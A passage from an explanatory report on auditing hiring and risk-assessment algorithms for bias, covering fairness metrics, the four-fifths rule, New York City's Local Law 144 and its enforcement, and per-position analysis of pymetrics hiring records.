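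Other replies question whether the base rates are fixed, or even correct. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and equal precision can both hold if people change their behaviour in response to the decision rule. This matters more to someone designing a rule than to an auditor, who has to use the base rates in the data. Chouldechova questions whether those rates are correct, because a reoffender whom the police never catch appears in the data as someone who did not reoffend. US police solved only 46 percent of reported violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes. If police catch one group's reoffenders more often than another's, differences in policing account for part of the measured gap in base rates.

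### Choosing a metric

None of these replies removes the need to choose, and the auditor can start by asking who suffers from which error. Saleiro and colleagues built a "Fairness Tree" with policymakers to guide this choice. An auditor using the tree focuses on false positives if the decision punishes people and on false negatives if it helps them.

Chouldechova shows how directly false positives can cause harm. Suppose defendants labeled high-risk get the longest permitted penalty and all others get the shortest. Among people who would not have reoffended, the gap in average penalty between the groups is then the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. With ProPublica's false positive rates of 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants, and penalties of 60 days or 0 days in jail, Black defendants who would not have reoffended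 would spend about 13 more days in jail on average than their white counterparts.

The choice of metric also depends on how many places are available. Saleiro and colleagues audited a model that picked 150 people, out of roughly 400,000, for help to keep them from returning to the criminal justice system. They compared false omission rates, the share of people not picked who did return. The rate was 5.6 percent for African Americans and 3.5 percent for white people, which they reported as a disparity in the model. But when a system passes over almost everyone, each group's false omission rate is practically the same as its base rate, and no choice of 150 people could have changed it much. Comparing true positive rates would have been more informative, because it would have shown what share of each group's future reoffenders the programme reached.

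Next, the auditor should check whether there is a trustworthy record of outcomes. Without one, estimates of true positive rates, precision and calibration are unreliable, so the auditor has to use selection rates and tests that alter the inputs instead. If the record covers only the people selected, the auditor can calculate precision but not error rates.

The law may require a particular metric regardless of the first two answers. The US federal guidelines on employee selection and New York City's law both call for selection rates. An auditor can report these and add the metric that fits the harm. For a hiring screen with good performance records for everyone who applied, this would be the true positive rate, since the main harm is that qualified people are rejected. For a pretrial risk score, it would be the false positive rate, with a calibration check so that judges know whether a score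 indicates the same risk in each group.

### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

The best-known threshold for selection rates is the four-fifths rule, under which US federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice adopted the rule as their common position in August 1978, when they replaced two conflicting sets of guidelines on hiring tests with a single set. *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, the EEOC notice that announced the change, describes the rule as a practical way to direct the agencies' attention to serious discrepancies, not as a legal definition of discrimination.

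The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) gives an example in which an employer hires 60 percent of white applicants, 51 percent of Black applicants (an impact ratio of 0.85), 48 percent of Hispanic applicants (0.80) and 45 percent of American Indian applicants (0.75). The four-fifths rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indian applicants, because only their ratio is below 0.80.

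The rule doesn't take account of chance, so auditors commonly add a two-proportion z-test. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people assessed, and s the selection rate of both groups combined:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

If the underlying rates were equal, chance alone would produce a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5 percent of the time. In the worked example, z is 0.15 / 0.0205, or 7.3, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If the system had assessed only 40 people in each group and selected 15 and 9, the impact ratio would still be 0.60, but z would be only 1.5.

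Auditors combine the two tests in different ways. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about four million applications that pymetrics had scored. They counted adverse impact only where the impact ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants. With more than 100,000 people in each group, chance cannot explain this gap, but the ratio is 0.90, so the combined test does not flag it.

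The guidelines are less lenient than this combined test. Under the federal regulations (EEOC, 2024), a ratio of 0.8 or higher can still count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, but the agencies may disregard a ratio below 0.8 that is based on small numbers. In 1979 they gave the ratio priority over significance tests because these tests often fail to detect even a large real difference in a sample of modest size.

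### How a threshold can mislead

The 1979 answers also show that an audit's result can depend on whether the auditor compares selection rates or rejection rates. Suppose an employer rejects everyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10 percent of Hispanic applicants and 4 percent of other white applicants. The selection rates are 90 and 96 percent, so the impact ratio is 0.94 and the policy satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the employer rejects Hispanic applicants at two and a half times the rate of other white applicants. The agencies said they would treat such a policy as having an adverse impact, because the figures came from large national samples and the difference mattered in practice. The policy would have passed the combined test that Bommasani and colleagues used.

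No system can break the four-fifths rule if every group passes at least 80 percent of the time, which makes the rule nearly useless for systems that rarely harm anyone. If a benefits agency investigates 3 percent of one group's claims and 1 percent of another's, the ratio of the shares not investigated is 0.98, even though the first group is investigated at three times the rate. When few people pass, the rule can flag a difference of only a few percentage points. If an employer selects 2 percent of men and 1 percent of women, the impact ratio is 0.50, although the rejection rates of 98 and 99 percent are almost the same. An auditor can avoid being misled by reporting the ratios of both favorable and unfavorable outcomes, along with the difference in percentage points. For a scarce benefit such as a job, the ratio of selection rates deserves more weight, and for a rare harm such as an investigation,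 the ratio of harm rates does.

Thresholds for error rates have the same problem. In the adjusted version of the worked example, the false positive rates were 13 and 8 percent. These rates satisfy a tolerance of 5 points, but the first is 1.6 times the second. Saleiro and colleagues apply the four-fifths idea to error rates by accepting any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, so they would flag this disparity.

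The pool of applicants can also distort an impact ratio. The 1978 notice warns that an employer who recruits widely among an under-represented group may attract unusually many applicants from that group and select a smaller share of them. An employer with a reputation for discrimination may put off all but the strongest candidates from the same group, which raises the group's selection rate and so lets the employer pass the test.

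### Intersectional groups

Intersectional groups are defined by more than one characteristic, such as race and sex together. A system can pass on each characteristic separately and fail on the combination. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the system selects 50 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women. The selection rate is 55 percent for both men and white applicants, and 50 percent for both women and Black applicants, so the impact ratios for sex and race are both 0.91. But Black women are selected only two-thirds as often as white women or Black men.

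In 1979 the agencies told employers that they did not have to compare subgroups defined by both race and sex, because a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex was "unlikely" to have one on a subgroup. The *Gender Shades* results for darker-skinned women are a reason to check anyway. New York City's law does cover combinations of race and sex, but it lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino object that this removes some of the people most exposed to bias. According to the census figures they cite, people of two or more races make up 3.4 percent of the city's population, with women at 1.8 percent and men at 1.6 percent. If applicants matched the population, an auditor would have to include the category as a whole but could leave out the separate results for women and men within it.

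Using smaller groups also increases the conflict between metrics. Bell and colleagues point out that a group's base rate lies between those of its subgroups, so dividing groups further never narrows the largest gap in base rates. The wider that gap, the harder it is for a system to satisfy several criteria even approximately.

The number of comparisons also grows quickly when an auditor combines characteristics. With two sexes and seven racial categories, analyzing sex and race separately takes seven impact ratios, one for sex and six for race. Combining them gives 14 groups and 13 ratios, and adding four age bands gives 56 groups and 55 ratios for every job. Many of these groups will be small, and Ferrara found that a fixed threshold often flags small groups because of random variation while missing real disparities in large ones.

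## Testing group totals (level 1)

A Level 1 auditor has only the numbers of people assessed and selected in each group, and calculates rates and ratios from them. New York City made this kind of audit compulsory for some hiring and promotion software. It was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024).

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening people with an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Most of the detail is in the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which began enforcing the law in July 2023.

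### Which tools the law covers

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses this output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the rule, a computer must have helped to choose the inputs and their weights, so the law does not cover a points system that a manager designed entirely by hand.

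An employer's use of the output can meet the "substantially assist or replace" test in three ways. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) illustrates them with résumé-screening software. The employer might use the software alone to decide who gets an interview. It might give the software's output more weight than any other factor, such as human reviewers' scores. Or it might use the software to overrule people, as when staff pick ten applicants to interview and the software then removes those it rates a poor fit.

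Coverage therefore depends on the employer's procedures as well as the software. An employer that gives the tool's score 40 percent of the weight and two reviewers' ratings 30 percent each needs an audit, but an employer that weights all three equally does not. Wright and colleagues point out that an applicant could meet the same tool at two employers and find a published audit at only one. Outsiders can't see the weights, so they can't tell whether the employer without a published audit has broken the law.

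The law covers screening at any stage, even if a person makes the final choice. It doesn't cover software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. For most employers, the job must also be tied to an office in the city.

### Who may audit

The rule disqualifies anyone who helped use, develop or distribute the tool, anyone who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, and anyone with a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company. It does not stop a vendor from commissioning the audit, so an auditor can count as "independent" while under contract to the company that sells the tool. The city keeps no list of approved auditors, according to the department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

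The legal duty falls on the employer, not the vendor. Wright and colleagues attribute this to the limits of a city's authority, which covers employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. But the vendor usually holds the data, so an auditor hired by the employer may struggle to get it.

### The required calculations

The auditor uses the two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups listed in a federal workforce report. The rule requires separate results for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each of the 14 combinations of the two, or 23 categories in all. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each category's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that only scores people, the auditor uses the scoring rate instead of the selection rate.

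The auditor must also report how many of the people assessed by the tool are of unknown sex or race. If the auditor leaves out the impact ratio for a category below the 2 percent limit, the summary must still give that category's size and its selection or scoring rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio with one division.

The rule includes a sample audit of a résumé screener. The tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48 percent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47 percent), an impact ratio of 0.98. The sample also contains a mistake that an auditor can catch from totals alone. In the table by race, the tool selects 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, but in the table by race and sex it selects 172 of 395. The 13 extra applicants in the first table could be people of unknown sex, but 13 people can't account for 32 extra selections. The impact ratio for Hispanic applicants is 0.97 using the first table's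 figures and 0.84 using the second's.

The rule defines the selection rate as the share of a category that moves forward in hiring or that the tool assigns to a class. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rule leaves open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and recruiters then interview 30 of the men and 20 of the women. The impact ratio is 1.00 for the tool's recommendations and 0.67 for the interviews.

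### Pooled data and test data

An audit should normally use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool, which may come from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum contribution, and under the department's guidance, the employers in the pool need not have hired for the same type of job. An employer that contributes 100 applicants to a pool of 50,000 can publish the pool's ratios, even though its own results could hardly affect them.

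If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, meaning any other data, including invented applicants. The summary must explain why the auditor needed test data and how they obtained it. An employer that has used a tool for three years and has plenty of records cannot use test data.

The department has not defined a "statistically significant bias audit", and the phrase is hard to interpret because statistical significance is a property of a difference between groups, not of an audit. An auditor who tests a perfectly even-handed tool should usually find no significant difference, however much data there is. The department presumably meant that an audit should have enough data to detect a difference of some size, but it did not say what size.

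Auditors aren't allowed to guess applicants' race or sex from other information, such as their names. Cen and Alur point out that an employer with thousands of applicants but no demographic records may therefore need test data. Producing test data requires running cases through the tool, which an auditor with only group totals can't do. The auditor must either get access to the tool or trust the vendor to run the cases.

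### Publication without a pass mark

The employer must post a summary in the employment section of its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the numbers of applicants, the rates and ratios, and the date the employer began using the tool. The summary must stay there for at least six months after the tool's last use. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice includes instructions for requesting an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

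A first violation costs up to $500, and later ones cost $500 to $1,500 each. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. These penalties are for failing to audit, publish or notify. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark and, according to the department's guidance, requires no specific action on the results. Employers remain subject to federal, state and city laws against discrimination, which other agencies enforce.

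In a second sample from the rule, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". Only 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 75 percent of Hispanic men, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish this result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, because the law sets no pass mark.

### What a ratio of 1.00 leaves open

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants and the tool recommends 540 people in each. Both selection rates are 54 percent, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the data are accurate, the auditor knows that the tool recommended these two groups at the same rate in this period. If the applicants are also a random sample of everyone who might apply, the ratio in that larger population is probably between 0.92 and 1.08.

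| Open question | What could still be true | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 600 people in each group are qualified, and the tool recommends 500 of them in group A but only 400 in group B | Individual records with outcomes |
| Job-relatedness | The tool picks 54 percent of applicants at random | A comparison of scores with later job performance |
| Causes | The tool marks down names common in group B, whose stronger qualifications make up the difference | Matched applications that differ only in the name, or access to the model |
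| Single jobs | The tool favours group A for one job and group B for another | Individual records that include the job |
| Age and disability | Everyone the tool rejects is over 50 | Totals by age and by disability |

The age example is close to a real case. Wright and colleagues mention a 2023 EEOC settlement over a hiring system that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit limited to race and sex could easily have missed this.

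Any of the problems in the table can exist when the ratio is 1.00, but that ratio gives the employer no reason to investigate. A low ratio would give it a reason, though most of the same questions would remain open.

### What employers published

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for audits as a job seeker would. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The sample of 391 employers came mainly from companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The researchers checked what the students found and then wrote to the employers, which turned up two more audits.

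In total, 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The students didn't submit applications, so they could not have seen notices that employers send by email.

These figures do not give a rate of non-compliance, because an employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided the law doesn't cover its tool, or might have hidden a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

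Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. However, employers had a reason to withhold bad results, because a low ratio on a public website could help someone sue them under federal law. Wright and colleagues calculate that the city's penalties for non-compliance come to at most $547,500 a year, and a federal lawsuit could cost much more. They also know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though they could not establish why.

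Interviews with people in the business support this explanation. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. (The Ada Lovelace Institute's account counts 17 people in 15 interviews.) Wright and colleagues report that some interviewees believed many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The group was small, and some of its members would gain from a stricter law, but their testimony is consistent with the incentives.

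A later and larger collection contains more low ratios. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, a team led from the ACLU, spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53 percent had at least one ratio below 0.8, but none of the low ratios came from comparing men and women without regard to race.

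The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with at least one low ratio. An audit can contain more than 20 ratios, many for small groups, so low ratios can be rare overall and still appear in half of all audits. Gerchick and colleagues also covered another year of audits and included some that vendors posted themselves.

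### Problems in the published audits

Gerchick and colleagues found that some audits using test data had little connection to real hiring. In one, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores don't depend on race or sex, so with enough invented applicants every ratio will be close to 1.00, however the tool treats real people. Another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate. About 16 percent of the reports used test data, and 75 percent used historical data. The researchers could not tell which kind the rest used.

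Pooling made the historical data hard to interpret. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington for tools made by HireVue contained many identical figures and probably came from the same underlying analyses. The rule allows employers to share an audit, but a reader of Pfizer's page usually can't tell how much of the data, if any, came from Pfizer's own applicants.

Under the rule, the group with the highest rate is the comparator, so no ratio can be above 1. Yet 54 percent of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors differed over which groups could serve as the comparator. Suppose a tool selects 60 percent of Asian applicants, 48 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.75 when measured against the Asian rate, as the rule requires, but 0.94 when measured against the white rate, which is too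 high to trigger the warning.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino met similar problems when they built software to automate these audits for Eticas. Eticas also sells a broader audit that covers much of what they find missing from the law, so they have a commercial interest in stricter rules. One of their main complaints is that companies can use data from any place and period. The population breakdowns in some published audits made them suspect that the applicants were not from New York. They recommend limiting audits to New York hiring in the previous 12 months. This would make audits more relevant and easier to compare, but it would shrink samples that are often too small already.

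Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's second concern is that the auditor depends on data from the company being audited. A vendor could improve its ratio by leaving out an unfavorable month or client, and the remaining totals might not reveal the omission. They suggest that regulators randomly select a small share of audited systems and run each one in the presence of its developers and auditors, to check that the data match the system. This would keep the basic audit cheap for most companies while giving all of them a reason to report honestly.

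### Enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. The fullest summary is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, on the blog of DCI, a consultancy that carries out bias audits.

The Comptroller's staff rechecked 32 companies that the department had already reviewed. The department had found one case of non-compliance. The staff found 17 potential violations, none of which has been tested in a hearing, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. All 32 companies came from the lists of published audits that the Cornell and ACLU researchers had compiled, so the comparison doesn't measure how many employers failed to publish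 a required audit.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and complaints rarely reached it. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general hotline, and 75 percent of them were misrouted, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt add that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool if they don't know it scored them.

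The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to train staff, track complaints, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. It declined to study why complaints were so few, to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, or to look for violations beyond those in complaints, so an employer that publishes nothing still runs little risk unless somebody complains.

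The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how automated employment decision tools and other algorithmic tools affect employees. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still listed Local Law 144 among the rules that employers using AI must follow, and pointed out the enforcement gaps that the Comptroller had found.

### The case for the law

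Local Law 144 gave the public information it probably would not otherwise have. Employers have little reason to volunteer their selection rates by race, and researchers could study 116 audits only because employers and vendors had posted them. Most of the criticisms above rest on those documents. Even Wright and colleagues consider the law a first step, since it forces some employers to measure outcomes and discuss whether they need these tools. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for its New York jobs.

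The law also gives auditors a common format. Because the categories and formulas are the same for every tool, a reader can compare a video interview with a résumé screener, and Gerchick and colleagues could combine the results of 11 auditors in one dataset. Auditors differed over the comparator, which shows that the format needs to be stricter, but these differences were visible only because everyone was supposed to calculate the same thing. Despite their complaints, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino welcome the law as an important step towards standard audits.

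A level 1 audit is inexpensive because the auditor needs a table of totals and some arithmetic. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say that their software performs the audit at a fraction of the cost of a manual one. A small employer can afford this, and a vendor doesn't have to reveal its code. If the city had required full access to every model from the start, fewer employers could have complied and vendors would have had more reason to resist.

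Critics can fairly reply that cheap audits are of little use if employers may choose whether to publish them, but several of their proposed fixes would keep the calculation just as simple. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer gives the result, and would have employers file their audits in a common public repository. They would also require figures for the alternative to the tool. Without these, an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.85 and asks for a human reviewer instead cannot tell whether the reviewer's ratio is any better.

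## Testing individual decision records (level 2)

A Level 2 auditor has one row for each decision instead of a table of totals. For a hiring screen, a row might give the date, the job, the site, the applicant's group, the score and the recommendation, and sometimes a later outcome such as a performance rating. The auditor can use these rows to recalculate the vendor's totals and then break down the results in ways the vendor did not.

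Suppose a tool recommends 50 percent of group A all year. It recommends 47.5 percent of group B until the vendor updates the model in July, and 32.5 percent after that. If equal numbers apply in each half of the year, the impact ratio for the whole year is 0.80, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the ratio since July is 0.65. Dated records let the auditor find this drop. They also make it harder for a vendor to leave out an unfavourable month, because the auditor can see that it is missing.

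### Splitting the totals by job

In the earlier example of a perfect impact ratio, the tool recommended 540 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. Suppose the records show that some of these applicants applied for one job and the rest for another.

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Lower impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 240 of 400 (60%) | 420 of 600 (70%) | 0.86 (group A) | 3.3 |
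| Finance job | 300 of 600 (50%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 0.60 (group B) | 6.3 |
| Both jobs | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 1.00 | 0 |

The finance job fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, and chance is not a plausible explanation. The tool would have had to recommend 80 more members of group B to match group A's rate. In the warehouse job, group A has the lower rate, but the ratio is above 0.80.

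Pooling hides this because a group's overall rate is an average of its rates in each job, weighted by the share of its members who applied for each. The overall rate is 54 percent for both group A (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 50) and group B (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30). Group B's higher rate in the other job partly offsets its lower rate in the finance job, and group B also gains because most of its members applied for the other job, which was easier to get. If each group had divided evenly between the jobs, the overall rates would have been 55 percent for group A and 50 percent for group B, a ratio of 0.91.

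Pooling jobs can also produce a gap that doesn't exist in any single job. In the earlier case of 400 applicants, the overall ratio for women was 0.72 even though women and men passed at the same rate in each job. An auditor with records should therefore report both the ratio for each job and the overall ratio. The ratio for each job shows whether the tool favours one group of applicants for that job, and the overall ratio can point to a stricter cut-off in the jobs that one group mostly applies for.

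The US guidelines on employee selection already direct employers to keep information on adverse impact "for each job" (*Documentation of impact and validity evidence*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). The guidelines may not last much longer, though the arithmetic of pooling does not depend on them. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that they are unconstitutional, and the EEOC has since sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

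### Error rates when outcomes are known

If the records include outcomes for everyone, as ProPublica's COMPAS data did, the auditor can compare error rates as well as selection rates. Employers rarely have outcomes for the people they rejected.

Sarah Bana, a co-author of the pymetrics study by Bommasani and colleagues, suggests a remedy in Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview for Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. She advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they do. Suppose the employer with the finance job gives a work test to everyone the tool recommended and to 50 randomly chosen rejected applicants from each group.

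| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended applicants who pass the test | 225 of 300 (75%) | 90 of 120 (75%) |
| Sampled rejected applicants who pass | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Estimated number of qualified people rejected | 60 of 300 | 84 of 280 |
| Estimated true positive rate | 225 of 285 (79%) | 90 of 174 (52%) |

Without the sample, the employer would have seen only the first row and might have concluded that the tool worked equally well for both groups. Samples of 50 give rough estimates, but even with the usual 95 percent margins, group A's true positive rate would be above 70 percent and group B's below 66 percent. The rejected applicants who are let through have to be chosen at random. If recruiters picked the ones who looked most promising, the employer would overestimate how many qualified people the tool had missed.

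### The pymetrics records

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of 4,197,168 job applications that pymetrics had scored. Between December 2018 and December 2022, 3,372,132 people had submitted these applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Each record contained the application date, position, employer, score and recommendation, along with race and sex where the applicant had reported them. Unlike the earlier cooperative audit of pymetrics, the study could therefore examine what happened to real applicants. The company could ask for the removal of confidential information before publication, but it could not veto the findings.

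The researchers followed pymetrics' practice of counting a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. They treated all other applicants as rejected because the average position drew 2,404 applications, more than recruiters could have read. This assumption is reasonable, but the records don't include the employers' decisions. An employer that interviewed only the "Highly Recommended" applicants could have had quite different ratios.

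| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
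| Group's applicants who applied to at least one | 18.5% | 30.7% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

Every pooled ratio satisfies the four-fifths rule, consistent with what pymetrics' own researchers had published. But when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in about one position in ten, and on Asian applicants in about one in twenty. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that pymetrics' owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment.

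The 25.9 percent figure is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to positions with adverse impact, not the share that the tool wrongly rejected. If the tool had recommended Black applicants in those positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward, or about 7 percent of all their applications. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications, or about 4 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, reports 26 and 15 percent as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications.

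Only one position in ten had adverse impact, but these positions accounted for a quarter of the applications because they averaged about 490 applications from Black applicants, more than twice the average for the positions tested. Part of the reason may be that a test is more likely to detect a real disparity when it has more data.

The researchers explain the contrast between the pooled and separate results with an imaginary tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs. Bana told Smith that this was "roughly the pattern we found". But in the published figures, pooling seems to have hidden large gaps more by averaging them with many small ones than by cancelling them against gaps in the opposite direction. Adverse impact on white applicants was rare, and Black applicants had a lower average impact ratio than white applicants in every occupational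 group. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.80 threshold, yet 8 of the 48 positions tested had adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering jobs had average ratios below 0.80, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, so an auditor who had pooled the results by occupation would have missed nearly all of the positions with adverse impact.

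Sex alone made little difference. The study found adverse impact on women in 17 positions and on men in one. It found more adverse impact when it combined race and sex, and 44 percent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Some of this increase is mechanical, because comparing more groups tends to raise the highest group rate, which lowers every other group's ratio.

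### Many tests and missing answers

At the usual 5 percent level, 772 tests would produce about 39 significant differences by chance even if every model were unbiased. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a standard method for limiting false positives across many tests.

The method uses each test's p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true rates were equal. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with a limit of 0.05 × k / m, where m is the number of tests. The largest k whose p-value is at or below its limit marks the cutoff, and the auditor counts that result and all those ranked before it as significant. Suppose five positions have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.60. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three positions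 are significant. Without the correction, the fourth would also be significant, because 0.045 is below 0.05.

The correction is meant to keep the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5 percent. It reduced the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82, and on Asian applicants from 75 to 47. The share of false alarms may be slightly higher than 5 percent because the z-test assumes the auditor chose the two groups in advance, while the four-fifths rule compares each group with whichever group did best.

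Bommasani and colleagues think the uncorrected figures may matter just as much for enforcement, since an agency can choose which employers to investigate. The right figure depends on how the auditor came to examine the position. An auditor who searches hundreds of positions for the worst one needs the correction, while one hired by an employer to examine a single position, chosen in advance, needs to correct only for the tests on that position.

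The study tested a position only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race. This excluded more than half of the 1,746 positions from the comparison involving Black applicants. The 82 positions that failed are 10.6 percent of those tested but 4.7 percent of the total, and nobody knows how many of the untested positions would have failed.

About 60 percent of applicants had no race on record, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. The researchers did not try to guess the missing data. They expect their results to understate total adverse impact, because they could not count affected applicants who had not reported their race, or affected positions where too few applicants had reported it. This is plausible for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction if people who reported their race fared differently from those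 who did not.

Much of the data also comes from outside the United States. About 42 percent of the employers had accounts in Europe, the Middle East, Africa or the Asia-Pacific region, and London was the city applicants named most often. For positions outside US jurisdiction, the four-fifths rule is a convenient benchmark with no legal force.

### Rejection across employers

Each applicant had the same ID across employers in the records, so Bommasani and colleagues could follow about 534,000 people who had made more than one application. Among those who applied to exactly four positions, 10 percent received no recommendations, compared with 4 percent of those who applied to ten. The 4 percent figure has attracted more attention, but it represents about 20 people out of only 522, while the 10 percent figure is based on more than 35,000 applicants.

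An audit of a single employer can't detect this pattern, because each employer sees only its own rejection. Pooling several employers' records helps only if the rows identify the same applicant across employers, and usually only the vendor can supply that information. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday, alleging that companies using its products had turned him down for more than 100 positions (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). Even if all of those employers had published bias audits, the audits could not have confirmed or refuted his account.

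Pymetrics contributed to repeated rejections by storing each applicant's game results and reusing them for up to 330 days, so a second application within that time did not involve a second test. The study also found 42 models in use at more than one company. An applicant scored twice by the same model received the same score both times, but this happened to few applicants, so most repeated rejections came from different models that scored the same game results similarly.

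#### The independence baseline

Some people will be rejected everywhere by chance even if employers decide independently, so the researchers needed to know how many repeated rejections to expect. They took the method from *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group. That paper illustrates the problem with two imaginary job markets in which employers wrongly reject 20 percent of good candidates. In one market, employers all wrongly reject the same people, who end up without a job, while in the other the errors fall on different people and everyone finds work. Because the error rates are identical, auditing each employer separately would not reveal the difference.

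If employers decide independently, an applicant's chance of failing everywhere is the product of the rejection rates. For positions with selection rates s₁ to sₖ:

P(no recommendation) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

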